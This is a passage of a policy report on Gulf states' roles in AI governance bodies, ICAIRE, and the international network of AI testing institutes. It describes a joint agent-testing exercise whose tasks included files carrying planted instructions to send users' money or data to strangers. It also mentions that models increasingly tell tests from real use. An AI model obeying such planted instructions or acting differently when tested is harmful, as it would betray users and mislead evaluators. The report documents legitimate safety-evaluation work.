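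Al-Ghamdi said the partnership would help extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East. This could be useful if it means recording incidents in Arabic-speaking countries, which English-language databases tend to miss. Unlike testing, recording incidents catches harm only after a system is in use.

The partnership's other projects include live data on countries' AI computing capacity, analysis of AI agents, a catalogue of tools for checking AI systems and a voluntary scheme for companies to report how they manage risk. The computing data will matter for Saudi Arabia, whose official and corporate figures for data centres are hard to reconcile. The reporting scheme is the closest the partnership comes to safety oversight, and Humain could take part in it without a new Saudi law.

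The UAE is not a member of the partnership. It signed a separate memorandum with the OECD in February 2026 at the World Government Summit in Dubai, renewing one from 2020. The OECD (2026) listed the memorandum's main areas as public governance, environmental policy, tourism and innovation. The UAE could apply to join the partnership at any time, and the fee would not deter it, but it may see little to gain because it already has close ties with most of the leading members.

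### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Secretary-General proposed the members on 4 February 2026 and the General Assembly appointed them for three years, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

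Tuka Alhanai, an assistant professor of computer engineering at New York University Abu Dhabi, is the member from the UAE on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. She studies how to make machine learning systems reliable enough to support sensitive human decisions, and she is a founding partner of an AI services firm. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed her appointment in *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) and called her one of two "representatives" from the Arab region. The other is Mennatallah El-Assady, an Egyptian who works at ETH Zurich. The word "representatives" is misleading because Alhanai does not speak for the region or the Emirati government.

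No Saudi sits on the panel, but it has only 40 seats for 193 member states, so this is not evidence of a lack of interest. Latifa Al-Abdulkareem, a member of the Saudi Shura Council, which advises the king, served on the temporary advisory body that first proposed the panel and the Global Dialogue. Al Olama also served on that body, so both states had people involved when the UN was designing its current AI institutions.

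Governments kept UN officials out of the panel's decisions about content but could not agree on detailed principles for how the experts should work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. This gives Alhanai and her colleagues a lot of freedom. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and critics have already questioned how it used that freedom. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objected that the report dwelt on the weakness of largely untested governance frameworks instead of building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act.

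The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments state positions there but do not negotiate binding rules. Alswaha, the communications minister, led the Saudi delegation. Al-Ghamdi held separate meetings, including one with the head of the International Labour Organization, and affirmed the kingdom's commitment to AI governance and to the "responsible and safe use" of AI, according to Arab News' *Kingdom highlights responsible AI governance in Geneva talks* (2026). He also met the head of UNESCO.

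SDAIA and the Riyadh ethics centre, ICAIRE, held a session there with the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), a Riyadh-based intergovernmental body that promotes the digital economy. RNA News' *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026) reported that the DCO launched a guidebook on ethical AI. For the UAE, Al Olama put access to technology and infrastructure first. Saudi Arabia therefore focused mostly on ethics and the UAE on development, and neither delegation seems to have offered anything on testing frontier models.

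### Advising without testing

A state can contribute to the International AI Safety Report without testing advanced models itself. The report describes model evaluations as one way of managing risk and explains their weaknesses, but it does not call for testing. For example, models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. A government can help check that description without promising to act on it. Chile and Kenya had nominees on the 2025 panel, and neither is expected to run a laboratory for frontier models.

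The two Gulf states differ from Chile because of the data centres they are building. If Saudi Arabia hosts the training of a future Grok model, its government could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the dangers of such models, because its adviser will have been reading drafts about them since 2024. Sitting on the panel does not oblige it to act, however. Any such obligation comes from the Seoul ministers' statement, in which Saudi Arabia recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations, and more loosely from the OECD Recommendation.

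The panel seat does provide contacts. Albalawi has worked on successive editions with a secretariat based partly in the British institute, and he belongs to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. If the Saudi government decided to set up a testing team, he would know whom to ask about recruiting evaluators and which published tests to distrust. The UAE has less continuity because it changed its nominee after the first full edition, though G42's reviewers have seen drafts of both editions.

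The writers summarise existing research, so joining the panel does not give a member access to a company's models or an institute's confidential results. Developers grant access to their models through agreements with bodies that have people able to use it. A single nominee also cannot pass on the practical skill of testing, which engineers learn by running evaluations and working out why they fail.

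Alhanai's teaching and research may therefore do more for Emirati safety expertise than her seat at the UN. Students who learn in Abu Dhabi how machine learning systems fail could staff a testing team there if the government creates one.

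## Riyadh's UNESCO-affiliated centre for AI research and ethics

Saudi Arabia has contributed mostly signatures and nominees to summits and panels, but it has built an institution for AI ethics. The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) has operated from Riyadh since 2023. It is a Category 2 centre, which means it carries UNESCO's name but is funded by its host state. Saudi officials often cite it abroad as evidence of the kingdom's commitment to responsible AI, which makes the meaning of its UNESCO affiliation important.

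### What UNESCO lends to a centre

UNESCO's Category 1 institutes are part of the organisation and answer to its Director-General. Its more than 100 Category 2 centres are legally separate from it and work on subjects ranging from groundwater to folk music.

A government proposes a centre, and UNESCO's secretariat studies whether the plan is feasible. The Executive Board then makes a recommendation, and the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, decides. The government and UNESCO then sign an agreement. UNESCO's *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres* (2016), whose text dates from 2013, includes a model agreement.

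Under the model, the host government provides all the money, premises and other resources that the centre needs. UNESCO may lend experts or exchange staff, but only within its existing budget. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* calls ICAIRE a "UNESCO-sponsored center", which could mislead readers into thinking that UNESCO funds it.

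A governing board runs the centre. The host government and UNESCO's Director-General each have a representative on it, and other member states that join the centre can ask for seats. Under the model agreement, UNESCO's representative has no veto. The board meets at least once a year, approves the centre's programmes, yearly work plan and staffing, and examines its accounts.

UNESCO can evaluate a centre at any time and must do so before renewing its agreement. The host country or the centre pays for the evaluation. The evaluators check whether the centre contributes to UNESCO's programme and does what the agreement describes. A centre could satisfy them by running good courses for foreign officials without affecting how its own government uses AI.

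UNESCO accepts no legal or financial responsibility for what a Category 2 centre does or fails to do, except for duties set out in the agreement. If ICAIRE advised a government that an AI system was safe and the system then hurt people, the victims would have no claim on UNESCO. UNESCO's main sanction is to end the agreement, which either side may do unilaterally. The centre would then lose the right to use UNESCO's name and logo.

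The 2013 model sets a six-year term, which would put ICAIRE's first renewal around 2030. ICAIRE's terms may differ, because UNESCO's Executive Board took up a new management framework in 2018 and 2019, according to the catalogue entry for UNESCO's *Instituts et centres de catégorie 2* (2019).

### From cabinet decision to statute

The Saudi cabinet created ICAIRE on 25 July 2023 and gave it legal personality and financial and administrative independence. Talks with UNESCO had already begun. A week later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Include AI Center under UNESCO* reported that the government wanted to complete the talks and obtain Category 2 status for the centre.

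That October, the kingdom's delegate told UNESCO's Executive Board that the centre would "amplify the Kingdom's regional and international role in artificial intelligence" and help achieve responsible use of AI (Saudi Arabia's delegation to UNESCO, *Speech by the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia at the 217th Executive Board*, 2023). The General Conference granted the centre Category 2 status in November, less than four months after the cabinet decision (Saudi Gazette, *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status*, 2023).

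In that vote, the member states only approved a centre, and Category 2 status gives the host no authority over anyone else's work on ethics. Saudi coverage has since overstated the decision. Asharq Al-Awsat wrote that the General Conference had selected Saudi Arabia "to lead the global AI ethics agenda".

The newspaper also called ICAIRE the first Category 2 centre dedicated to AI ethics, which is true only if "dedicated" means the centre does little else. An older Category 2 centre, the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Slovenia, has worked on AI ethics since it opened. It hosted a regional consultation on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics and helped combine the comments from other regions, according to IRCAI's *AI and Ethics*.

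Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE signed their agreement in September 2024, on the first day of the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, signed for UNESCO. Abdullah Al-Ghamdi signed for the Saudi government, and Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* identified him as both president of SDAIA and chairman of ICAIRE's board. He therefore signed for one party while chairing the board of another. UNESCO's model does not forbid this, since it reserves a board seat for the host government, but it is hard to see who could have argued for the centre's interests if they had differed from the government's.

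The cabinet approved ICAIRE's statute in August 2026, and the official gazette published it that month. The cabinet had granted the centre independence three years earlier, though some reports presented it as new. Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute* called the approval a procedural step. UNESCO's model requires a centre to have a founding act that sets out its legal status and includes UNESCO in its governing body, and the statute probably serves as that act.

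### Functions, money and independence

The statute has 23 articles and gives ICAIRE four functions, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*:

- backing AI research and development;
- promoting awareness and discussion of that research and its ethics;
- advising on AI policy;
- building capacity, which mostly means training.

ICAIRE may also offer technical consulting, publish research, open branches abroad and make agreements with foreign bodies. Its activities cover all of UNESCO's member states. It can charge fees and accept donations, grants and endowments, so its money need not all come from the Saudi treasury. The board sets plans and internal rules and monitors the finances, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24.

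None of these powers lets ICAIRE demand anything from an AI developer, but they are broad enough for the centre to do much more than it does now. It could hire engineers to test models as part of its research, and it could sign an agreement with a foreign developer for access to a model.

ICAIRE is fully independent of UNESCO in law, but its independence from SDAIA is doubtful. *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), an entry the Saudi contact point submitted to the OECD's AI policy database, lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation. A former director, Abdulrahman Habib, had been deputy research director at SDAIA and led work on the national AI ethics principles, according to his OECD profile, *Abdulrahman Habib*. Al-Ghamdi still chaired the board in September 2026.

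SDAIA builds and runs AI systems as well as setting policy for them. For example, it has supplied software that analyses camera footage of the crowds at the Hajj. The software may save lives by warning of a crush, but similar tools can also track individuals, and an ethics centre would normally ask where the footage goes. At ICAIRE, the head of SDAIA would have to approve any such study of the agency's own software as part of the work plan.

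### The 2021 Recommendation

ICAIRE exists to advance UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the organisation's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The text begins with broad values such as human dignity and environmental protection. It then derives ten principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and applies them to eleven policy areas, from health to employment.

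Governments have slightly firmer duties under the Recommendation than under a summit declaration. UNESCO's constitution requires members to put each recommendation before the competent national authorities and to report on what they have done. The content is still not binding, so a government can meet these duties while doing very little to implement it.

Some of the provisions are more concrete than the summit texts. Under them, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to it. Responsibility must always lie with a person or an organisation, never with the AI system. SDAIA likewise holds the developer and the operator responsible when a system causes harm, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026).

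The Recommendation discusses testing mainly in connection with ethical impact assessments, which are structured reviews of whom an AI system might affect and how. It calls on governments to introduce these assessments. If a system may threaten human rights, those who develop or use it should test it widely before it goes on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. Companies would therefore do most of the testing. The Recommendation also calls for audits and encourages governments to consider certification schemes, but it does not call on them to set up their own laboratories.

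Under the Recommendation's principle on safety and security, developers should prevent unwanted harm and vulnerability to attack throughout a system's life. The Recommendation has no provisions on biological weapons, models that evade human control or thresholds at which a developer should stop. UNESCO adopted it a year before ChatGPT came out, when few diplomats were thinking about such dangers.

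A lawyer could still argue that a model able to help someone make a pathogen threatens the right to life, so its developer ought to test it under the Recommendation. But the usual impact assessment would probably miss the danger, because assessors start from a known use, such as sorting job applications, and ask whom it might harm. Evaluators of frontier models look for abilities that the developer never intended and that users may not have found yet, which requires specialists who try to draw those abilities out.

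UNESCO also has limited reach over the companies that matter most for severe risk. The United States, home to most leading developers, was not a member when the Recommendation passed. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### Courses, a glossary and an Olympiad

Training is the largest of ICAIRE's activities for which figures are available. Its main programme, ELEVATE, aims to train 25,000 women in AI and machine learning by 2027, with a focus on developing countries. ICAIRE says the programme reaches more than 100 countries and names Google Cloud and Microsoft as partners, but it does not give a number of graduates alongside the target. ELEVATE seems to predate ICAIRE, since SDAIA and Google Cloud announced a programme with the same name and target in 2022.

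In September 2024, ICAIRE, with IRCAI and UNESCO, held an International AI Olympiad in Riyadh for young people. Ninety contestants from 25 countries took part, and 44 won awards. ICAIRE describes it as the world's first AI Olympiad, but a similarly named competition had taken place in Bulgaria a month earlier.

The centre has published reports, explainers, policy guidance, and a glossary of AI and ethics terms in Arabic, English and French. The glossary may be useful to officials who negotiate AI texts in Arabic, because they need settled words for ideas such as "alignment" or "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and inconsistent translations cause confusion. ICAIRE has also invited researchers to join a collaborative project on AI ethics principles and practice, according to its *Newsroom*.

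Readiness assessments may be the most useful service ICAIRE could offer governments. UNESCO's method is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, skills, research and infrastructure, and the answers show what the country still needs to put the Recommendation into practice. The method assesses countries rather than AI models, but an honest assessment would show if a government had nobody able to test advanced AI.

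ICAIRE's documented role in these assessments is small. Gad (2024), in *Al-Ghamdi*, reported two sessions on the method in February 2024, around the time of UNESCO's ethics forum in Slovenia. In August 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat published a long account of the centre's achievements that mentions workshops and capacity building but names no country whose assessment ICAIRE completed. It also gives no figures for people trained or studies published by the centre.

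The rest of ICAIRE's record is largely meetings. It brought Arab countries together to discuss AI ethics and called for clear standards and practical measures, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Discusses Ethical Use of AI with Arab Countries*. In July 2026 it urged responsible and inclusive use of AI at a UNESCO science conference, according to Arab News' *Experts urge responsible use of AI at major Paris conference* (2026). This is a reasonable amount of activity for a three-year-old centre, but it is difficult to tell how much of it has changed what any government does.

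### The Riyadh forum of September 2026

ICAIRE's most prominent event so far was the fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. Prague, Kranj in Slovenia and Bangkok hosted the earlier forums. SDAIA and UNESCO co-hosted the Riyadh forum in collaboration with ICAIRE, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum*. ICAIRE also planned a research workshop there with UNESCO and IRCAI.

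UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Anany, had called the forum a chance to help global AI governance keep up with innovation (Ajel News, *UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI*). Al-Ghamdi told the delegates that countries should work together and turn shared principles into action (Hassan, 2026, *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*). He also said that Saudi Arabia had launched more than 40 academic programmes since the start of the year, Al-Eqtisadiah reported.

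On 15 September, Al-Ghamdi and Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's Deputy Director-General, co-chaired a closed meeting of ministers that led to a joint statement calling for stronger international cooperation on AI ethics. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reported that more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended.

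The size of that audience is weak evidence of support for the statement, because only Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE issued it. Unlike governments at Bletchley, the ministers did not endorse the text by attending. Al-Ghamdi represented Saudi Arabia at the meeting and chairs ICAIRE's board, so he had a leading position in two of the three issuers.

SDAIA held its Global AI Summit in Riyadh from 15 to 17 September, alongside the forum and under the crown prince's patronage. The summit, which SDAIA has organised since 2020, is separate from the series that began at Bletchley. SDAIA uses it to announce partnerships, including ICAIRE's agreement with UNESCO in 2024. Holding the two events together made it easy for ministers who had come to discuss ethics to see what the Saudi AI sector had to offer.

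ICAIRE interpreted the week mostly in terms of the kingdom's reputation. *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (Hassan, 2026) reports ICAIRE's view that hosting the forum confirmed Riyadh as an active partner in AI governance.

### ICAIRE beside an AI safety institute

Like the British AI Security Institute, ICAIRE depends on companies' goodwill. It has no known agreement to test any developer's models. Its dealings with Google and Microsoft, which both develop advanced models, concern courses for women entering the field.

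The British institute employs more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. ICAIRE lists a director, Majid Alshehry, and six colleagues who work on governance, ethics and training. The centre may employ others, but it has not advertised itself as an employer of people who test frontier models.

ICAIRE publishes an "AI Radar", which sorts new AI and data tools into those to use, try out, assess or watch. In this kind of chart, assessing a tool means considering whether an organisation should adopt it. That helps a ministry choose software, but it does not measure whether a model could assist a cyber attack.

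The two bodies also have very different access to government decisions. After a cyber attack on Britain's welfare department in late 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools and the institute had briefed him, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The institute was also about to publish its letter to him on the subject. ICAIRE can recommend policies to governments, but the Saudi government has no known duty to consult it before licensing a data centre or releasing a state company's model.

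| Function | British AI Security Institute | ICAIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release | None known |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | A small team working on governance, ethics and training |
| Testing | Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, among others | None known |
| Publication | Test methods and selected results | Glossary, reports, policy guidance |
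| Role in state decisions | Briefs ministers; cannot block a release | Gives policy recommendations |

More money and staff could close most of these gaps, but ICAIRE's link to UNESCO would still make it poorly suited to sensitive work. Tests for biological or cyber risk produce information that governments keep secret, and developers are nervous about sharing unreleased models. A centre that serves all of UNESCO's members, and may have several of them on its board, would struggle to reassure governments or developers. If Saudi Arabia wants to run such tests, it should probably create a separate body and leave ICAIRE to publish what is safe to share.

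### Does ethics work lead to oversight?

Supporters of starting with AI ethics can point to Singapore, whose government published a framework for responsible AI in 2019, turned the principles into a software toolkit for checking systems in 2022, and designated an AI safety institute in 2024. Ethics work can teach officials to ask who is responsible for a system, what data went into it and who might be harmed, which are some of the habits that safety testing needs. It can also give them colleagues abroad to ask for help.

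Ethics rules can also create demand for testing. SDAIA says a developer or operator is responsible for harm its system causes. A court deciding such a case would need someone who could examine the system and explain what went wrong, so the government might find it worthwhile to train such people.

Critics reply that ethics work can take the place of oversight. They use the term "ethics washing" for principles and committees that make regulation look unnecessary. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019 about an expert group he had served on, after its ethics guidelines for the European Commission dropped firm language on uses of AI that should be off limits. ICAIRE could have the same effect less visibly. When a foreign minister asks what Saudi Arabia is doing about dangerous AI, Saudi officials can describe a UNESCO centre, a forum and thousands of training places, and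 the minister may not ask anything further.

After 2019, however, the EU passed the AI Act, which has fines and enforceable duties, and its drafters drew on the guidelines that Metzinger had criticised. The guidelines did not achieve this by themselves. The European Parliament, courts and campaign groups could all press for binding rules, whereas Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament or independent campaign groups to do so. The crown prince could order such rules much faster than the EU passed them, if he wanted them.

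There is little sign so far that ICAIRE has displaced a safety institute the kingdom would otherwise have built. The UAE appears to have no equivalent centre, yet, like Saudi Arabia, it had not joined the network of institutes by July 2026. Singapore's example is a weak guide to Riyadh's future because the Singaporean toolkit already gave engineers practice in running tests, which ICAIRE's courses and glossary do not.

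ICAIRE could take a first step in that direction, without any frontier expertise, by carrying out an ethical impact assessment of Humain's Arabic-language model, ALLaM, under UNESCO's Recommendation. It could check how the model treats women, religious minorities and foreign workers, and whether its safeguards work in Gulf dialects. If the results were unflattering and Al-Ghamdi's board published them anyway, other governments would have a good reason to trust the centre with harder work.

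## Absence from the network of AI safety institutes

No Saudi or Emirati body belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Several of the governments with the most experience of testing advanced AI use the network to compare their methods. Joining would probably be the quickest way for either state to learn testing from people who already do it.

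### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The statement refers to a network "among key partners" but does not specify who the partners would be or how another country could become one.

The British government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the agreement more boldly, as a commitment to launch the network. On the same day Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced her own plans for a network and a first meeting near San Francisco, according to *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

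The list of members changed before that meeting. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Statement of Intent and appeared to be members, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

Officials and scientists from the ten members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and launched the Network, with the United States as its first chair. The Network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) sets out four priorities: research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development".

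The network's members wrote "we plan" before each priority and qualified it with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member has to run a given number of tests or share its results with the others. Joining therefore commits a government to little more than sending competent people, though a summit declaration requires even less.

UK AISI last listed the members in July 2026, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They were the same ten as at the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list still showed those ten names on 11 November 2026. No new member appears to have joined since.

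### A joint test, step by step

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran three joint testing exercises in its first year. In an early exercise, they tested two open-weight models with prompts in ten languages. The Network reported that they wrote 6,000 new translated prompts for this exercise and ran more than 130,000 prompts related to cyber security.

The third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that plan a task, use software tools and act on a user's behalf. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The participants cared more about how to test agents than about how these agents scored, and they kept the models anonymous.

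Singapore's team began by collecting 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public test sets, some of them designed for chatbots (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The team rewrote the chatbot tasks so that the agent had to act, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. All the tools were simulated, so agents could not actually transfer stolen money.

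In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Other tasks were innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Another group, used only to test for leaks, included sensitive information that a careless agent might reveal. For example, a user might ask the agent to post the tweets in a file, one of which contained a password.

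The participants then translated the tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Including the English originals, there were about 1,400 tasks, close to UK AISI's count of about 1,500. The tools were harder to translate than the tasks because programmers in Tokyo or Nairobi may write parts of a tool in English, so the participants tried to follow local coding habits.

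Singapore ran the tests on two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. It saved each agent's full trajectory, meaning the prompt, reasoning, tool calls and final answer. Two other models then judged each trajectory as a pass or a fail. People who knew the languages marked the same trajectories, and the team counted how often they disagreed with the judge models.

The agents passed only about 40% of the time in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall. The best result in any single language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. In an earlier exercise that tested conversations, models had passed up to about 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and topics were different, but it suggests that a model that refuses to describe a fraud may still help commit one.

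An agent could fail by acting dangerously, by refusing an innocent request or, in the tasks with traps, by being unable to use the tools. A pass rate of 57% therefore reflects both unsafe behaviour and incompetence, and a more capable agent could score higher without being more cautious. The participants recognised this problem and also recorded whether an agent's reasoning was consistent and whether it invented facts.

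The model judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of trajectories and the other on about 28%, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. The human markers could see the judges' verdicts while marking, which may have influenced their own marks, so the real disagreement could be higher.

The British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models' ability to carry out cyber attacks with a set of hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU's AI Office helped run these tests. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Raising the randomness of the answers made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other.

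The most useful finding was that, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the agents ran into faults in the virtual machines (simulated computers) they were using. They could still have solved the tasks in other ways, but a tester who read only the final scores would have underestimated the models. Engineers learn to look for such faults by reading transcripts, and teams from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU shared that work.

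The participants did not test the agents in Arabic. They tested them in Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, none of which is an official language of any member of the network, because somebody on the teams could work in those languages. A Saudi or Emirati team could have done the testing in Arabic.

### The name without "safety"

The members agreed to the new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, held alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became Network Coordinator. In that role it helps shape the joint work but has no announced power over the other members. In 2026 it committed to turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

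The trade news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. In 2024 the members had said they wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to reduce harm. When the British government announced the new name, it talked about trust, adoption, jobs and innovation, and mentioned neither risk nor harm.

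The American government moved further from the original purpose. It was taking part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It most likely had China in mind, but because the United States was the network's founding chair, this aim makes it awkward for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both hereditary monarchies, to seek membership, even though they are close American partners.

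The members' practical work has changed less than their explanations of it. They were already more interested in methods than in results when they tested agents in July 2025, and have continued to compare methods since. Their work also still covers severe risk, since Canada's institute has written for the Network about how to handle test material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The new purpose affects which abilities members think are worth measuring. In San Diego, members and companies discussed whether an evaluator should begin with a risk model, a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They left the question open, partly because some evaluations measure only how well a model performs, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A network set up purely to reduce harm would have found that much harder to do.

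The network's new language is easier for the two Gulf governments to adopt. Officials in both already talk about trust and adoption, and they could now join without appearing to accept that AI is mainly a danger. But joining would give them less assurance, because a member can now work entirely on general measurement and never test a model for a dangerous ability.

### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the members published the points they agreed on. They said evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check the transcripts for errors, state how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages and cultures.

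The members' first full guidance document followed in July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not make. It covers four matters:

- setting an objective and choosing existing tests that suit it;
- keeping results comparable, by controlling both how the model produces its answers and how the evaluator scores them;
- elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can really do;
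- running the tests, including keeping logs and finding bugs.

Elicitation is probably the most important of these for safety, since a badly prompted model can look harmless.

The guidance covers only automated tests of language models, in which software, often another model, does the scoring. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what it omits, including building new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming, tests of agents, and human uplift studies. Human uplift studies measure whether people do better at a task with a model's help than without it. They are one of the more direct ways to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers the ministers named at Seoul.

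Three institutes also published answers to questions left open in February. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to first work out which decision a test will inform, and to start with quick checks. The Canadian institute argued for openness about methods, but for withholding dangerous test data and techniques that defeat a model's safeguards.

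The guidance and the three essays are public, so engineers in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi can use them without joining the network. The French advice is especially suited to a new testing team. Non-members miss out on the arguments behind the guidance and on practice running tests alongside more experienced colleagues. They may also miss the material that Canada wants to withhold, although members have not promised to share all of it with each other either.

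Even members of the Network share only some information with each other. Just before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warned that companies might give less access to an institute that passed on its results. They also suggested that governments might share tests on national security risks only with states that already exchange intelligence with them. If Saudi Arabia or the UAE joined, it would therefore probably not see British findings on an unreleased model.

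### How a state gets in

The Network has no published entry requirements. Adan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for taking decisions, and they regarded it as a gathering of separate bodies rather than an organisation. Neither the members' mission statement nor their main announcements since then have set out any rules. CSIS thought that, by default, the members worked by consensus or by opting in to particular projects. A new country would presumably need the agreement of the existing members, or at least of the most influential ones.

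A country does not need an AI safety institute to join the network. The US government invited experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", according to the announcement that Route 422 Business Advisor reprinted as *U.S. Secretary of Commerce and U.S. Secretary of State Announce Inaugural Convening* (2024). The founders described themselves as institutes and "government mandated offices". Before the launch, CSIS noted that Australia and Kenya had not said whether they would create institutes, and that France had a testing programme but had not named an official institute. Australia and France have set up institutes since joining.

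Having an institute does not guarantee membership in the network. India announced one in January 2025 and hosted the AI summit a year later, but it is not on the list of members.

Governments have also housed their institutes in different kinds of organisation. Singapore put its institute in a university research centre, South Korea in a state laboratory for electronics and telecommunications, and Japan in an agency that promotes information technology. Given these precedents, Abu Dhabi could nominate a team at its AI university, and Saudi Arabia one inside SDAIA. Other members might object that SDAIA both promotes and oversees the AI industry, but the Japanese agency has the same two roles in information technology.

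Kenya is the closest precedent. Like the UAE and Saudi Arabia, it did not agree to the Statement of Intent in Seoul and joined only the ministers' statement the following day. Four months later the US government announced Kenya as a member of the network, and Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, represented it in San Francisco. He called Kenya a founding member, and KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported that it was the only African country there.

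The US government does not seem to have explained why it chose Kenya. One possible reason is that the mission statement emphasizes including every region, and without Kenya the Network would have had no African member and no developing country. Another is that the Biden administration wanted to strengthen relations with Kenya, whose president had paid a state visit to Washington in May 2024. Neither reason has much to do with the ability to test frontier models. Kenya has still contributed to the testing by writing the fraud tasks and helping to read the cyber transcripts.

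Kenya's case suggests that in 2024 an invitation depended more on the American government than on a country's technical record. The Middle East was another region without a member. Adan and colleagues named the UAE, after China, as a country close to the frontier of AI development that the Network had left out. They argued that leaving out such countries made it harder to agree on consistent safety standards.

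One proposal suggested three levels of membership to bring in more countries. Countries with an established institute would be core members with votes. Countries just beginning work on safety would be associates, with places in working groups and access to some shared material. Others with useful expertise could be observers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would both have fitted the associate level. It would also have suited a country that had a serious programme but whose cyber security or politics worried the core members.

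CSIS preferred to ask each applicant for a minimum level of expertise, because a larger group would be slower and members with less expertise would take up the others' time. The members do not appear to have adopted either idea.

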